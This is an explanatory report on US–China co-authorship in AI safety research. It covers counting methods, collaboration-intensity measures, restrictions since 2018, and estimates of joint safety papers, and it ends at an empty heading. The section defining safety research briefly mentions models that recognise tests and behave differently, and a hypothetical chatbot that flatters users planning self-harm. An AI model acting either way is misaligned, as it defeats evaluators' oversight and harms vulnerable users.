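# US–China co-authorship in AI safety research under technological decoupling

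## What a joint paper is, and which restrictions bear on it

AI safety research aims to make artificial-intelligence systems reliable, robust and aligned with human intentions, and to prevent them from causing serious harm. Researchers in the United States and China do much of it, and some of them write papers together. Since 2018 the two governments have reduced their countries' ties in technology, research and talent, which is usually called decoupling. This report covers what has happened to joint research on AI safety since then.

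Collaboration on safety may hold up better than collaboration on the rest of AI. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, argue that rival companies and countries often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Their contributors include people from Tsinghua University, Alibaba and Huawei as well as UC Berkeley, OpenAI and Anthropic. But agreeing on an agenda takes much less commitment than running experiments together for a year, and a safety paper may need the same visas, chips and grants as any other AI paper. Conditions for collaboration have also worsened. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025 and found that international collaboration peaked in 2017–2021. They call the years since 2022 a phase of "strategic bifurcation".

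### How databases count a joint paper

A joint paper lists at least one institution in the United States and at least one in China. Databases read this off the addresses printed with the authors' names. Citizenship and birthplace play no part, and neither does the amount of work each side did. Three cases show what follows:

- A Chinese citizen at Stanford writes with a colleague at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper counts, because it carries one US and one Chinese address.
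- Two Chinese citizens, one at Stanford and one at MIT, write together. The paper does not count.
- One researcher holds posts at a US university and a Chinese one, and prints both addresses on a paper with no co-authors. Most datasets count it, although nobody has collaborated with anybody.

*Cross-Border Tech Research Metrics*, a public dataset with its own AI safety category, counts a paper once for each pair of countries where its authors work. The dataset comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A paper from New York University, Oxford and Peking University adds one joint paper to each of three pairs: US–UK, US–China and China–UK. Adding an author from Harvard would not change these counts, since each country counts once per paper. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence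 Index Report 2023*, an annual survey from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, likewise treats four US and four Chinese authors on one paper as a single collaboration. An author's country is determined by their address at the time of writing. In an example from ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a professor moves from Texas to Tokyo. Her old papers still count for the United States and her new ones count for Japan, wherever she was born.

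The second case covers a very large body of work. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* (Xie and Freeman, 2023) estimates from authors' names that 26.9% of 2018 papers from US institutions had an author born in mainland China and working in the United States. Only about 12% had both a US and a Chinese address. Among papers from Chinese institutions, 38.3% had an author who had earlier published from a US address. These figures cover English-language journal articles across the sciences, not AI alone. Counting joint papers therefore misses most of the human connection between the two research systems. The count can also mislead about visa policy, because a doctoral student who cannot enter the United States and writes remotely from Beijing with the intended supervisor produces a joint paper that would otherwise have been purely American.

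The third case matters because declared double posts have become rarer. Caixin's *How to Mend a Deepening Rift in China-U.S. Science Cooperation* (2022) cites a *Nature* analysis that found the number of authors declaring both US and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% in three years. Some may have given up a post, and others may have stopped printing the second address. Either way, the count of joint papers can fall even when no two people have stopped working together. *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration* (Kitajima and Okamura, 2023) addresses this by tracking researchers as well as papers. If someone lists both countries one year and only the United States the next, the study records a flow of knowledge from China to the United States and none in the other direction.

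Missing data are also a problem. In *A half-century of global collaboration in science and the 'Shrinking World'*, Okamura (2022) had to exclude every publication without a known country, which was 30–40% of recent output even in better-documented fields such as nanotechnology. According to ETO's documentation for its *Country Activity Tracker*, the sources miss many Chinese-language publications and the data for recent years are incomplete.

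The data lag is large enough to change the apparent trend. Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022) counted 9,660 joint AI papers for 2021, which seemed to be a fall since 2019, but a co-chair of the index could not tell whether the fall was real or due to a delay in the data. A year later, Stanford HAI put the 2021 count at about 10,470, and the series showed slow growth instead. The later edition also added a search for Chinese-language papers, so lag may not explain the whole revision. A small fall in the latest year of any such series is weak evidence of a real decline.

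### Count, share and adjusted rate

Even with perfect data, "collaboration fell" can mean several things. Take two invented years in which Chinese output grows much faster than American output:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US papers | 100,000 | 110,000 |
| Chinese papers | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Joint papers | 10,000 | 12,000 |
| Joint papers as a share of US papers | 10% | 10.9% |
| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 4.8% |
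| Joint papers relative to the two countries' average output | 10% | 6.7% |

The count rises by a fifth. American researchers are slightly more likely than before to have a Chinese partner on a given paper, and Chinese researchers are half as likely as before to have an American one. The adjusted rate in the last row, a type of collaboration intensity, falls by a third. All of these figures are correct. The count measures how much joint work exists, and the adjusted rate is a better measure of whether the two systems are moving closer together or further apart.

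The pattern in the invented table is close to the real one. *An Age of Disentangled Research* (Schwaag Serger and Martins, 2023) finds that since about 2017 joint papers have made up a larger share of American output than of Chinese output. Figures in *Scientific American* show that the number of Chinese papers with co-authors from any foreign country rose while their share of Chinese output fell. The share peaked at 26.6% in 2018, or roughly 110,000 articles. It then fell by 7.2% by 2023, while total output almost doubled to 759,000. If that 7.2% means percentage points, the 2023 count would be about 147,000, well above the 2018 count. If it means a relative fall, the 2023 count would be higher still.

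The same effect could occur in safety research. According to ETO's *AI safety* page, Chinese output of English-language safety papers grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. The number of joint safety papers would also have had to grow by 365% to keep its share of the Chinese total.

Researchers correct for growth in different ways. Okamura divides joint papers by all papers with an author from at least one of the two countries. By that measure, collaboration between the United States and Japan barely changed over a decade in which their joint papers increased. ASPI's *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, from an Australian security think tank, divides joint papers by an average of the two countries' outputs and gives a paper less weight when it also has authors from third countries. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) measures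 how far collaboration departs from chance by comparing the observed links between countries in AI with links in a randomized network.

The choice of measure affects when the decline appears to begin. ASPI finds that US–China collaboration across 74 critical technologies peaked in 2019, and Okamura's measure starts to fall at about the same time in most of the fields he studied. But *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026), which models each country's tendency to work with every other country, puts the US–China tendency near zero and falling further since 2015. The main American restrictions began three years later, so they cannot fully explain the fall on this measure.

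### Separating a restriction from everything else

Economists often estimate the effect of a particular restriction using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period.

Suppose 1,000 US researchers have Chinese co-authors and 1,000 otherwise similar researchers have British ones. Before a crackdown on ties to China, each group publishes 2,000 papers a year. Afterwards, the China-linked group publishes 2,100 a year and the British-linked group 2,400. If both groups would have grown equally without the crackdown, its estimated effect is 100 − 400 = −300 papers a year. Someone looking only at the China-linked group could miss this loss because that group's output still rose.

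The estimate depends on the assumption that the two groups would have grown alike without the crackdown. Researchers usually check whether the groups followed similar trends in earlier years, which helps but cannot rule out another event affecting one group at the same time as the crackdown. The pandemic is the obvious candidate. The OECD's *Growing securitisation in technology risks co-operation on responses to global crises* suggests both pandemic travel limits and visa denials as possible reasons for the fall in US co-authorship with China, and the two overlapped in time. The crackdown can also affect the comparison group. If some China-linked researchers respond by collaborating with British-linked colleagues, the second group's output may rise, and the method then overstates the damage.

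### What safety researchers study

Robustness research is the study of whether a system keeps working when its inputs differ from those it learned from. The difference may be accidental, such as fog on a camera lens, or deliberate, such as stickers that make an image classifier misread a road sign. Much of the work is finding inputs that make a model fail and then training or redesigning the model to handle them.

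Casper and Mindermann define alignment as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and add that current work emphasises behaviour. A chatbot can be robust, answering reliably in all conditions, and still be misaligned because it consistently flatters its users, even when they describe plans to harm themselves.

Dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious damage if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. Evaluators test, for instance, whether it can carry out a cyberattack, help with biological weapons or deceive people. One design, the uplift study, compares how well people with access to the model perform a task with how well people without it do. Evaluators try to measure both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Some recent models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which makes a reassuring result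 harder to trust.

Some of these topics are probably more exposed to decoupling than others. A method for making image classifiers robust to noise involves little secret knowledge, but a good test of a model's skill at biological weapons involves knowledge that both governments guard.

The available counts mostly lump different kinds of safety research together. ETO defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This includes robustness, alignment, testing, explainability, bias and some research on how people interact with AI. The number of joint "safety" papers could therefore rise because of work on bias or image recognition while joint work on dangerous capabilities stayed close to nil. The definition ordinarily excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning and all research agendas,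 so the Singapore document would not qualify. ETO staff labelled sample articles by this definition, then built a classifier to imitate their judgement across the English-language AI literature, and ETO tells users to treat the results as estimates.

### The restrictions, 2018 to 2026

Most of the measures below affect the people, money, equipment and software that go into a paper. Their effect on publication counts should therefore lag, since papers from projects already under way have yet to be published. Okamura notes that publishing a result in a peer-reviewed journal often takes several years, though preprints shorten the delay in AI.

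The sequence started in 2018, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began asking dozens of American institutions to look into their researchers' foreign ties, according to Setopati, a Nepali news site. The Justice Department's China Initiative followed in November and ran until February 2022, according to Kitajima and Okamura. Pressure continued under later administrations. The Biden administration renegotiated the two countries' science agreement to narrow its scope, according to ASPI.

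| Date | Measure | Acts on |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NIH starts inquiries into grant holders' foreign ties | People and money |
| November 2018 – February 2022 | China Initiative: prosecutions for economic espionage and undisclosed ties to China | People |
| From October 2019 | US Commerce Department adds Chinese AI companies, and later universities and AI laboratories, to its Entity List, which requires licences for controlled exports | Goods, including software and technology |
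| May 2020 | Proclamation 10043 bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions tied to China's military | People |
| January 2021 | A presidential memorandum, NSPM-33, tells US agencies to standardise disclosure of foreign posts and funding by grant applicants | Money |
| August 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act excludes members of "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards | Money |
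| July 2023 | China's broadened counter-espionage law takes effect | People |
| December 2024 | The two governments sign the narrower science agreement | People and money, through government programmes |
| May 2025 | US State Department announces that it will revoke some Chinese students' visas | People |
| March 2026 | NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduces a sanctions rule | Publication |

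## How joint US–China papers in AI as a whole have changed

By the broadest count, researchers in the United States and China wrote about four times as many joint AI papers in 2021 as in 2010. By then the annual number had almost stopped growing, at a little over 10,000. AI research as a whole kept expanding, so joint papers probably made up a shrinking share of it. US and Chinese researchers still wrote far more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and the number of their joint papers at NeurIPS was rising slightly as late as 2025.

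### The count up to 2021

Joint papers appeared to start declining in 2021. The South China Morning Post's *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war* compared the first count for that year, 9,660, with more than 10,000 the year before. Stanford HAI also reported small declines between most other countries, including among the United States, Canada and Europe, and tension between Washington and Beijing is unlikely to explain those. Late-arriving data would lower the count for every pair of countries, and the pandemic could have done so too.

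Stanford HAI reported the revised 2021 count of 10,470 joint papers as growth of 2.1% over 2020, the slowest since 2010. This implies about 10,250 joint papers in 2020. The original 2020 figure was already above 10,000, so the revision added at most about 250 papers to 2020, compared with 810 to 2021. The new search for Chinese-language papers should have raised neighbouring years by similar amounts, so most of the papers added to 2021 had probably reached the databases late.

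The Chinese-language search may have affected counts more at the start of the series. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) put the increase since 2010 at fivefold. The next year's report put it at only fourfold, although its count for 2021 was higher. Its count for 2010 must therefore have been higher too, at about 2,600 papers instead of about 1,900. Both multiples are round numbers, so the actual revision to the 2010 count could be much smaller.

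A third figure for the same year comes from ETO's Country Activity Tracker, which shows joint AI papers rising about 3% from 2020 to 2021. ETO compared this with work by Japanese government analysts, who reportedly found that US–China papers across all fields fell 5% in 2021, while internationally co-authored papers in general rose 7%. By these figures, US–China co-authorship held up better in AI than in the rest of science, at least for that year. The comparison is loose because the Japanese analysts used data from Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, while ETO combines several sources.

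The 2.1% and 3% figures do not independently confirm each other. According to CSET's *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, the tracker used CSET's merged collection of scholarly literature, which is also the source of Stanford HAI's counts.

Even a 3% rise was slow for AI, since the number of AI journal articles worldwide grew by 14.8% in the same year, according to Stanford HAI. Conference papers had been falling since 2019, which offsets some of that growth, but joint papers very likely still fell as a share of all AI papers. Between 2010 and 2021, joint papers rose fourfold while total AI publications rose about 2.5-fold, from 200,000 to almost 500,000, so the joint share grew from roughly 1.3% to 2.1%.

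### Why the databases disagree

The larger disagreements are about the number of joint papers. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) uses ETO data to count more than 46,000 joint AI papers over the past decade. Stanford HAI's original series has about 30,000 for 2019 through 2021 combined. If both counts covered the same set of papers, the other seven years would average around 2,300 papers, less than the 2010 level in the revised index. The two therefore almost certainly cover different sets, perhaps because ETO changed its sources or its definition of AI between the counts.

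Language coverage is one reason for such gaps. CSET's data include China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese-language publications, and CSET's *Counting AI Research* warns that its results may differ from those of analyses that leave the database out. Adding Chinese-language papers can raise China's total a lot but the joint count only a little, since American co-authors mostly publish in English. Joint papers would then look like a smaller share of Chinese research even if collaboration had not changed.

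Databases also differ widely in what they count as AI. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) summarises an analysis by Daniel Hook, chief executive of the research-data company Digital Science, that found 60,000 AI publications worldwide in 2024. Stanford HAI counted eight times as many for 2021. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes only full-length papers from 13 leading conferences.

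| Source | Data | Period | AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | CSET's merged collection, English and Chinese | 2021 only | about 496,000 |
| Ellis | Dimensions | 2024 only | 60,000 |
| *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* | OpenAlex | 1990–2021 | 1.99 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | Web of Science | 2000–2025 | 1.4 million |
| Li and colleagues | 13 conferences | 2000–2024 | 106,622 |

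These series should not be combined, because comparing a 2021 figure from one with a 2024 figure from another would mostly measure the difference between the databases. For the same reason, a count of joint safety papers should be compared with a count of joint AI papers from the same source, and preferably from the same release of it.

### Joint papers relative to output

ASPI defines collaboration intensity as

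$$I(A,B) = \frac{C(A,B)}{\sqrt{R_A \times R_B}}$$

where $C(A,B)$ is the amount of joint work between countries A and B in a year, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their total research outputs. The denominator is the geometric average, meaning the square root of the two outputs multiplied together.

The choice of average matters most when the countries differ greatly in output. Suppose a country that publishes 5,000 papers a year writes 500 of them with a country that publishes 250,000. The ordinary average of the two outputs is 127,500, which gives an intensity of 0.4%. The geometric average is about 35,400, which gives 1.4%. The larger country's output almost entirely determines the ordinary average, so its collaboration with any small partner looks weak. For the United States and China, the difference is modest. In the second year of the previous section's invented example, intensity would be 7.2%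 with the geometric average and 6.7% with the ordinary one.

China published about 139,000 AI journal and conference papers in 2021 and the United States about 44,000, based on Stanford HAI's figures for each country's share of the world total. Dividing the 10,470 joint papers by the geometric average of those two totals, 78,000, gives a rough intensity of 13%. The true value is lower, because the joint count also includes preprints, books and theses, which the two totals leave out.

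ASPI gives less weight to papers with authors from third countries, so $C(A,B)$ can fall if teams add more of these authors, even when the number of joint papers stays constant.

On this measure, ASPI finds that the intensity of US–China collaboration is falling back towards its 2005 level. Dividing by output makes the decline after the 2019 peak steeper, because the dataset has five times as many publications for 2024 as for 2005. ASPI links the timing of the decline to American research-security policy, especially the China Initiative. The finding is only suggestive for AI, because the dataset pools more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies, including fields such as nanomaterials. A fall in a few large fields could produce the 2019 peak even if collaboration in AI peaked later or has not peaked at all. Stanford HAI's revised count of joint AI papers was still rising in 2021.

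*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* covers AI alone and reaches a similar conclusion using a different method. Luca Gallo and his co-authors note that a raw count of joint papers is a poor measure of how close two countries are. In 2021, Italy wrote 198 AI papers with France and Tunisia wrote 52, but France accounted for almost 15% of Tunisia's international collaborations and about 5% of Italy's.

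To allow for this, they build a network for each year, with countries as nodes and the number of joint papers as the strength of each link. They then generate 500 random networks for that year, keeping each country's number of partners and total international collaborations about the same on average. These networks show how many joint papers two countries would have if only these totals mattered. The final score is the gap between the real and expected numbers, measured in standard deviations.

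American and Chinese researchers wrote fewer joint papers than expected, and the shortfall grew over the whole period from 2000 to 2021. The number of joint papers kept rising, but the expected number rose faster. Citations between the two countries followed the same pattern.

There is good evidence that the distance between the US and Chinese research systems grew, but weaker evidence that politics caused it. The trend began long before the restrictions of 2018. The largest producers of AI research have also mostly diverged from one another, and so have the largest producers within Europe, where no comparable conflict exists. A big research system offers many possible co-authors at home and attracts partners from smaller countries, so some of the US–China divergence may be due to the size of the two systems.

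Zhang and colleagues place the break later, in 2022. They describe a Western-led network up to 2009, China's rise as a second pole from 2010 to 2016, and a peak from 2017 to 2021. The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues are dating phases of the whole international network. International collaboration can peak while the United States and China, its two largest members, work together less than their size would predict. Zhang and colleagues also find that China publishes the most, but the United States remains more influential in the structure of the network.

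### Machine-learning conferences

Li and colleagues compare five fields in five-year periods using papers from leading conferences, which publish faster than most journals and which computer scientists consider equally prestigious. In 2020–2024, about 40% of computer-vision papers had authors in more than one country, as did 38% of papers on the web and information retrieval. In natural-language processing, the international share rose from 11% to 31% over the full period. But in machine learning, represented by the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, it dropped sharply in 2020–2024, to well below that of the other four fields.

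Li and colleagues suspect that worsening US–China relations have held back joint research. As evidence, they report that US–China links made up only about 8% of international collaboration in machine learning, compared with about 15% in web research and about 12.4% across the five fields together. They also cite the 2.1% growth reported by Stanford HAI as a sign of contraction, although collaboration was still growing slowly.

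Missing data could explain at least part of the drop. The share of machine-learning papers with an industry author also fell sharply in 2020–2024, to 11.4%, which is strange for conferences where Google and DeepMind are among the most frequent industry contributors. Li and colleagues suggest that companies moved to other topics and built their own research teams. But both shares depend on the affiliations recorded in OpenAlex, an open database of publications, and a paper with no recorded affiliations would count as neither international nor industrial. Some affiliations are certainly missing. The list of most-cited papers gives no institution for the papers that introduced PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and BERT, an influential language model.

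This problem affects the 8% figure less, because that figure compares US–China links only with other international links. But it covers one period, so it cannot show that US–China work in machine learning has declined.

Li and colleagues also calculate the proportion of all possible author pairs on a paper who work in different countries. In most fields this proportion peaked in 2010–2014 and then fell, and in machine learning it had fallen to 5% by 2020–2024. Larger teams can lower it without any loss of foreign partners. If one author is abroad, two of the three pairs on a three-person paper cross a border (67%), compared with four of the ten pairs on a five-person paper (40%). In the study's general AI field, average team size rose from between two and three authors in 2000–2004 to between four and five in 2020–2024.

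For the most recent years, the best direct count covers NeurIPS alone. WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* reports the following:

| NeurIPS | Papers | Joint papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4,497 | 134 | 3.0% |
| 2025 | 5,290 | 141 | 2.7% |

The number of joint papers rose by 5% while the conference grew by 18%, so the joint share fell. Keeping the 2024 share would have taken about 158 joint papers in 2025, 17 more than there were. I would not read much into that gap, because random variation would produce one this large or larger about one time in three even if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

 

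Measurement error could also account for the fall in share. Will Knight, who wrote the WIRED piece, downloaded the papers and had Codex, OpenAI's coding model, write a script to search the author fields for American and Chinese institutions. He checked as many results as he could by hand and warns that such models make surprisingly stupid mistakes. A script like this can miss an institution listed under an unfamiliar name or assign a multinational company to the wrong country, for instance if someone at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory lists only "Microsoft". Missing 17 joint papers out of 5,290 would be enough to produce the whole fall.

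The NeurIPS figures make a collapse unlikely. They also cast some doubt on the drop that Li and colleagues found in machine learning. If about 3% of papers are joint US–China papers, and US–China links are about 8% of international links, then about 37% of papers should be international, which is close to the share in computer vision. This is only a rough check, because it combines data from one conference with data from three, and counts of papers with counts of links between countries.

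WIRED also looked at how researchers in each country use AI technology developed in the other. Among the papers from 2025, 292 with authors at Chinese institutions featured the transformer, a model design that Google researchers invented, and 106 made substantial use of Meta's Llama models. Sixty-three papers with authors at US organisations used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers in the two countries can therefore depend heavily on each other's work while writing few papers together.

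### Data for 2025 and 2026

The Sino-Singapore AI Association and Singapore Management University analysed 118,000 AI papers from the first quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026. About 60% involved more than one institution, and collaboration between institutions in different countries accounted for 29.9%, according to Caixin's *AI论文跨机构合作占比六成 国际跨机构合作占29.9%* (2026). Caixin gives no separate figure for US–China collaboration.

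NCSES, the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics, found that 37% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2022 had a foreign co-author. That share covers only American papers, and the United States collaborates abroad more than some other large producers do, so the lower worldwide figure is not evidence of a decline.

*China's research ties weaken* (Chuang, 2026) describes a Chinese research community that appears to be moving away from international collaboration while Britain, Germany and the United States expand theirs. This fits the longer trend in China's figures, but it concerns research in general and is not specific to joint AI papers with Americans.

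### Whether other Western partners replaced American ones

In 2021 American researchers were by far China's most frequent partners in AI. Stanford HAI gives these counts for the largest pairs:

| Pair | Joint AI papers in 2021 |
|---|---|
| United States–China | 10,470 |
| United Kingdom–China | 4,130 |
| United States–United Kingdom | 4,040 |
| United States–Germany | 3,420 |
| China–Australia | 2,800 |
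| United States–Australia | 2,610 |
| United States–France | 1,830 |

Canada and China do not appear among the largest pairs, so they presumably wrote fewer than 1,830 AI papers together.

Nearly half of China's international collaborations in ASPI's 74 technologies involved US researchers in 2016, and the figure is now slightly more than one in four. This decline could mean that Chinese researchers replaced American partners with others, or that they dropped American partners and found nobody new. Distinguishing between the two requires looking at collaboration as a share of all Chinese papers.

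Scientific American reports that, across all sciences, the share of Chinese papers with any foreign co-author fell by 7.2% between 2017 and 2023, while the share with an American co-author fell by 6.4%. The article attributes the overall fall mainly to the American one, which makes sense only if both numbers are percentage points. On that reading, all other countries together account for a little under one point of the fall. The number of papers they wrote with China rose greatly, about as fast as China's total output, but not enough to offset the fall in the American share.

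Western countries differ a good deal within that total. British collaboration with China levelled off from 2021, according to ASPI, after the government made research security central to its international research policy. Money from UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, for joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022. In AI specifically, *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* finds that Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China between 2000 and 2021.

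Elsewhere in the EU, France, Italy and the Netherlands moved closer to both the US and China in AI, unlike Germany. Canada did too. ASPI also finds that Italy's ties with China grew steadily, and connects this to the European debt crisis, after which Italian researchers with little money at home relied more on well-funded Chinese partners. Australia moved closer to China in AI up to 2021, but Australian Research Council funding for projects with China-based collaborators fell from A$90 million in 2019 to A$33 million in 2024.

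Ellis reports Hook's finding that China has become the top AI collaborator of the United States, Britain and the EU. This seems to contradict some of the above, but China now publishes as much AI research as those three combined, so it can be Britain's largest partner and still account for fewer British papers than its output would predict.

Some of China's fastest-growing collaboration has been with countries outside the West. Between 2005 and 2024, Saudi Arabia rose from 46th to eighth among China's partners in ASPI's ranking by intensity of collaboration, and Pakistan had overtaken Japan by 2019. In AI, replacing American partners with British ones would take a very large shift. A 10% fall from the 2021 level of US–China papers would remove about 1,050 papers a year, and Britain and China would have to write 25% more papers together to replace them.

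## How many joint papers there are on AI safety

American and Chinese institutions probably published between about 400 and 1,300 joint papers on AI safety from 2019 to 2024. That range is an inference from national totals and a study of one subfield. Exact yearly counts exist in the cross-border dataset that ETO's *Documentation* describes, but ETO's written reports on safety research give only national totals. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) used the joint counts in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, but charted them as percentages of American output.

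### National totals

ETO's Research Almanac, a website that profiles fields of research, gives these figures for English-language safety articles:

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles among the most cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 1,643 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 916 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 264 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 313 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 209 |
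| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 230 |

An article with authors in two countries counts toward both countries' totals. Carnegie Mellon University produced the most articles, with 646, followed by Tsinghua with 588. Among the most-cited articles, Tsinghua leads with 145 to Carnegie Mellon's 126. Tsinghua has been a strong potential partner for American safety researchers throughout the period.

The classifier that picked out these articles was trained on provisional labels produced by simple rules, not directly on the staff's hand labels. ETO wrote the rules to guess the label from keywords and other clues, such as the year of publication. It kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that when a rule labeled an article as safety research, the label was correct at least 74% of the time.

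The 74% figure applies to individual rules, and the classifier trained on all of them may be better or worse. If it makes mistakes equally often on joint papers and on others, the counts will be off, but the ratio of joint papers to total output will be about right. The classifier could also treat some kinds of joint work differently. Under ETO's definition, papers on public policy are less likely to qualify, as are papers that base their argument on better benchmark scores.

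Counting only English-language papers lowers the Chinese total much more than the joint count, so collaboration looks somewhat closer than it is.

Missing addresses are probably a bigger problem. The Almanac's percentages imply about 56,000 safety articles worldwide, but the ten largest producing countries account for only about 31,800, even with international articles counted more than once. More than 40% of the articles therefore have no recorded author in any of those countries. Some come from smaller producers such as South Korea and Singapore, but many probably have no recorded country at all. Papers with no country data are missing from the American, Chinese and joint totals alike, so they have little effect on the ratio. A joint paper with only its American address recorded distorts the ratio more, because it is counted in the American total but not in the joint one.

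Earlier editions of the same data show how far the estimates can move. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* covers 2017–2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers the six years from 2018. The totals marked with an asterisk follow from the published percentages:

| Period | Safety articles | US share | Chinese share | US articles | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 12,000* | 3,600* |
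| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 13,500* | 5,400* |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000* | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 |

The American total fell by roughly 1,700 between the last two editions. The newer edition replaced 2018 with 2024, a year in which American researchers almost certainly published more, so ETO must have changed its data or methods. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes an overhaul of its records of authors' institutions, which may account for the difference. Revisions like this one probably explain much of the apparent halving of the US share, from 40% to 21%.

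### The joint series in ETO's data

ETO's Country Activity Tracker also shows counts of joint papers. Using its AI safety field, Bucknall and colleagues find that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the most frequent partner of American safety researchers. China was still first in 2022, the last year they treated as complete. They also find that a large majority of American safety research had no foreign co-author.

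China's first place reflects its size more than how closely its researchers work with Americans. The Almanac's totals show that China published 2.7 times as many safety articles as Britain. Using the geometric average from ASPI's formula, China would need about 1.66 times as many joint papers as Britain to match Britain's collaboration intensity with the United States, but it could rank first with well below that number. The date of the change is a little uncertain, because the chart uses data from 2024 and ETO's *Documentation* for the tracker records a major data update in October 2025.

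ETO's published file omits any pair of countries with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year, because errors in matching authors to countries could badly distort such small counts. A missing row for Canada and China could therefore mean anywhere from 0 to 24 joint papers that year. AI Supremacy Index's *Data Processing*, which documents an online ranking of countries, reports 181 rows in the safety file and 10,569 in the file for AI as a whole, with each row covering one pair of countries in one year. From 2015 to 2025, that averages about 16 pairs a year for safety and 960 for AI.

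The same documentation gives 2023 as the last complete year. The joint series therefore ends a year earlier than the Almanac's national totals, and it is of little use for judging anything the two governments did in 2025 or 2026.

ASPI's technology tracker has a category relevant to robustness, adversarial AI, which covers attacks on AI systems and defences against them. But ASPI's study of US–China collaboration pools its 74 technologies and gives no separate figure for adversarial AI. ETO has no separate file for robustness or alignment either.

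Other researchers could produce these counts without waiting for ETO or ASPI. According to ETO's *Documentation* for a set of OpenAlex-compatible labels, anyone can look up which OpenAlex papers the safety classifier selected. Researchers could then use the authors' addresses to count joint papers, and the titles and abstracts to sort them by topic.

### A joint count for research on AI bias

One part of safety research in ETO's broad sense, the study of AI bias, has both a published count of joint papers and national totals to compare it with. AI bias means systematic errors that harm particular people or groups. For *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) searched several publication databases, added the proceedings of a leading fairness conference, followed citations to find more papers, and screened the results by hand, which left 692 papers.

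American researchers appear on 389 of the AI safety papers. Their most frequent foreign partners are in the United Kingdom (29 joint papers), Canada (17), Germany (14) and China (13). Shrestha and colleagues conclude that researchers in the field exchange knowledge mostly within a few Western countries.

The comparison looks different once the size of each partner comes in:

| Partner | Partner's papers | Joint papers with the US | Joint share of partner's papers |
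|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 79 | 29 | 37% |
| Germany | 60 | 14 | 23% |
| China | 60 | 13 | 22% |

China and Germany, a close US ally, published the same number of papers and wrote almost the same number with Americans. Britain leads both in co-authorship with Americans, perhaps partly because of a shared language and the offices that American AI companies run there.

Chinese researchers also wrote five papers with British partners, three with Italian partners, and three with partners in Hong Kong, which the study counts separately. The overall pattern is still centred on the West, mainly because few of the papers come from anywhere else.

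US authors appear on 56% of the papers in the sample, compared with 21% in ETO's data for all safety research. The higher share may be partly due to the selection method, because the study added one conference's full proceedings to its database searches. China accounts for 19.1% of contributions on language models and the same share on recommender systems, but only 1.5% on general fairness methods, by far the largest topic. The 13 joint papers are probably concentrated in the topics where Chinese researchers are active, although the study doesn't break them down by topic.

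### Estimating the joint total for safety

The average of the two national totals in the Almanac is about 9,300 papers:

$$\frac{11{,}829 + 6{,}772}{2} \approx 9{,}300$$

If there were 930 joint papers, collaboration intensity would be 10%, and about 8% of American safety papers and 14% of Chinese ones would be joint. The intensity would be 5% with 465 joint papers and 20% with 1,860.

The bias study gives some idea of which of these is closest. Its American total is more than six times its Chinese total, so the type of average matters a lot. Its 13 joint papers are 5.8% of the ordinary average and 8.5% of the geometric average. The geometric figure is better to apply to ETO's data, where the two countries' totals are closer. The geometric average of the Almanac's totals is 8,950, and 8.5% of that is about 760 joint papers over six years.

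The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 13 papers. That count is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 7 to 22, which gives a range of roughly 400 to 1,300 joint papers. The range accounts only for chance, and the true figure could lie outside it if bias research has closer or looser US–China ties than the rest of safety research.

Another rough estimate gives a similar number. The National, citing ETO data, reported more than 46,000 joint papers across all of AI over a decade, and ETO estimates that safety makes up about 2% of AI research. If safety papers were joint as often as other AI papers, there would have been about 920 joint safety papers in that decade, most of them since 2019. The true number may be lower, because ETO finds that Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research overall.

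This check assumes that collaboration is as close on safety as on AI in general, so it can't show whether it is closer. ETO's data would allow that comparison, but neither its reports nor Bucknall and colleagues make it.

### What fast Chinese growth does to the joint share

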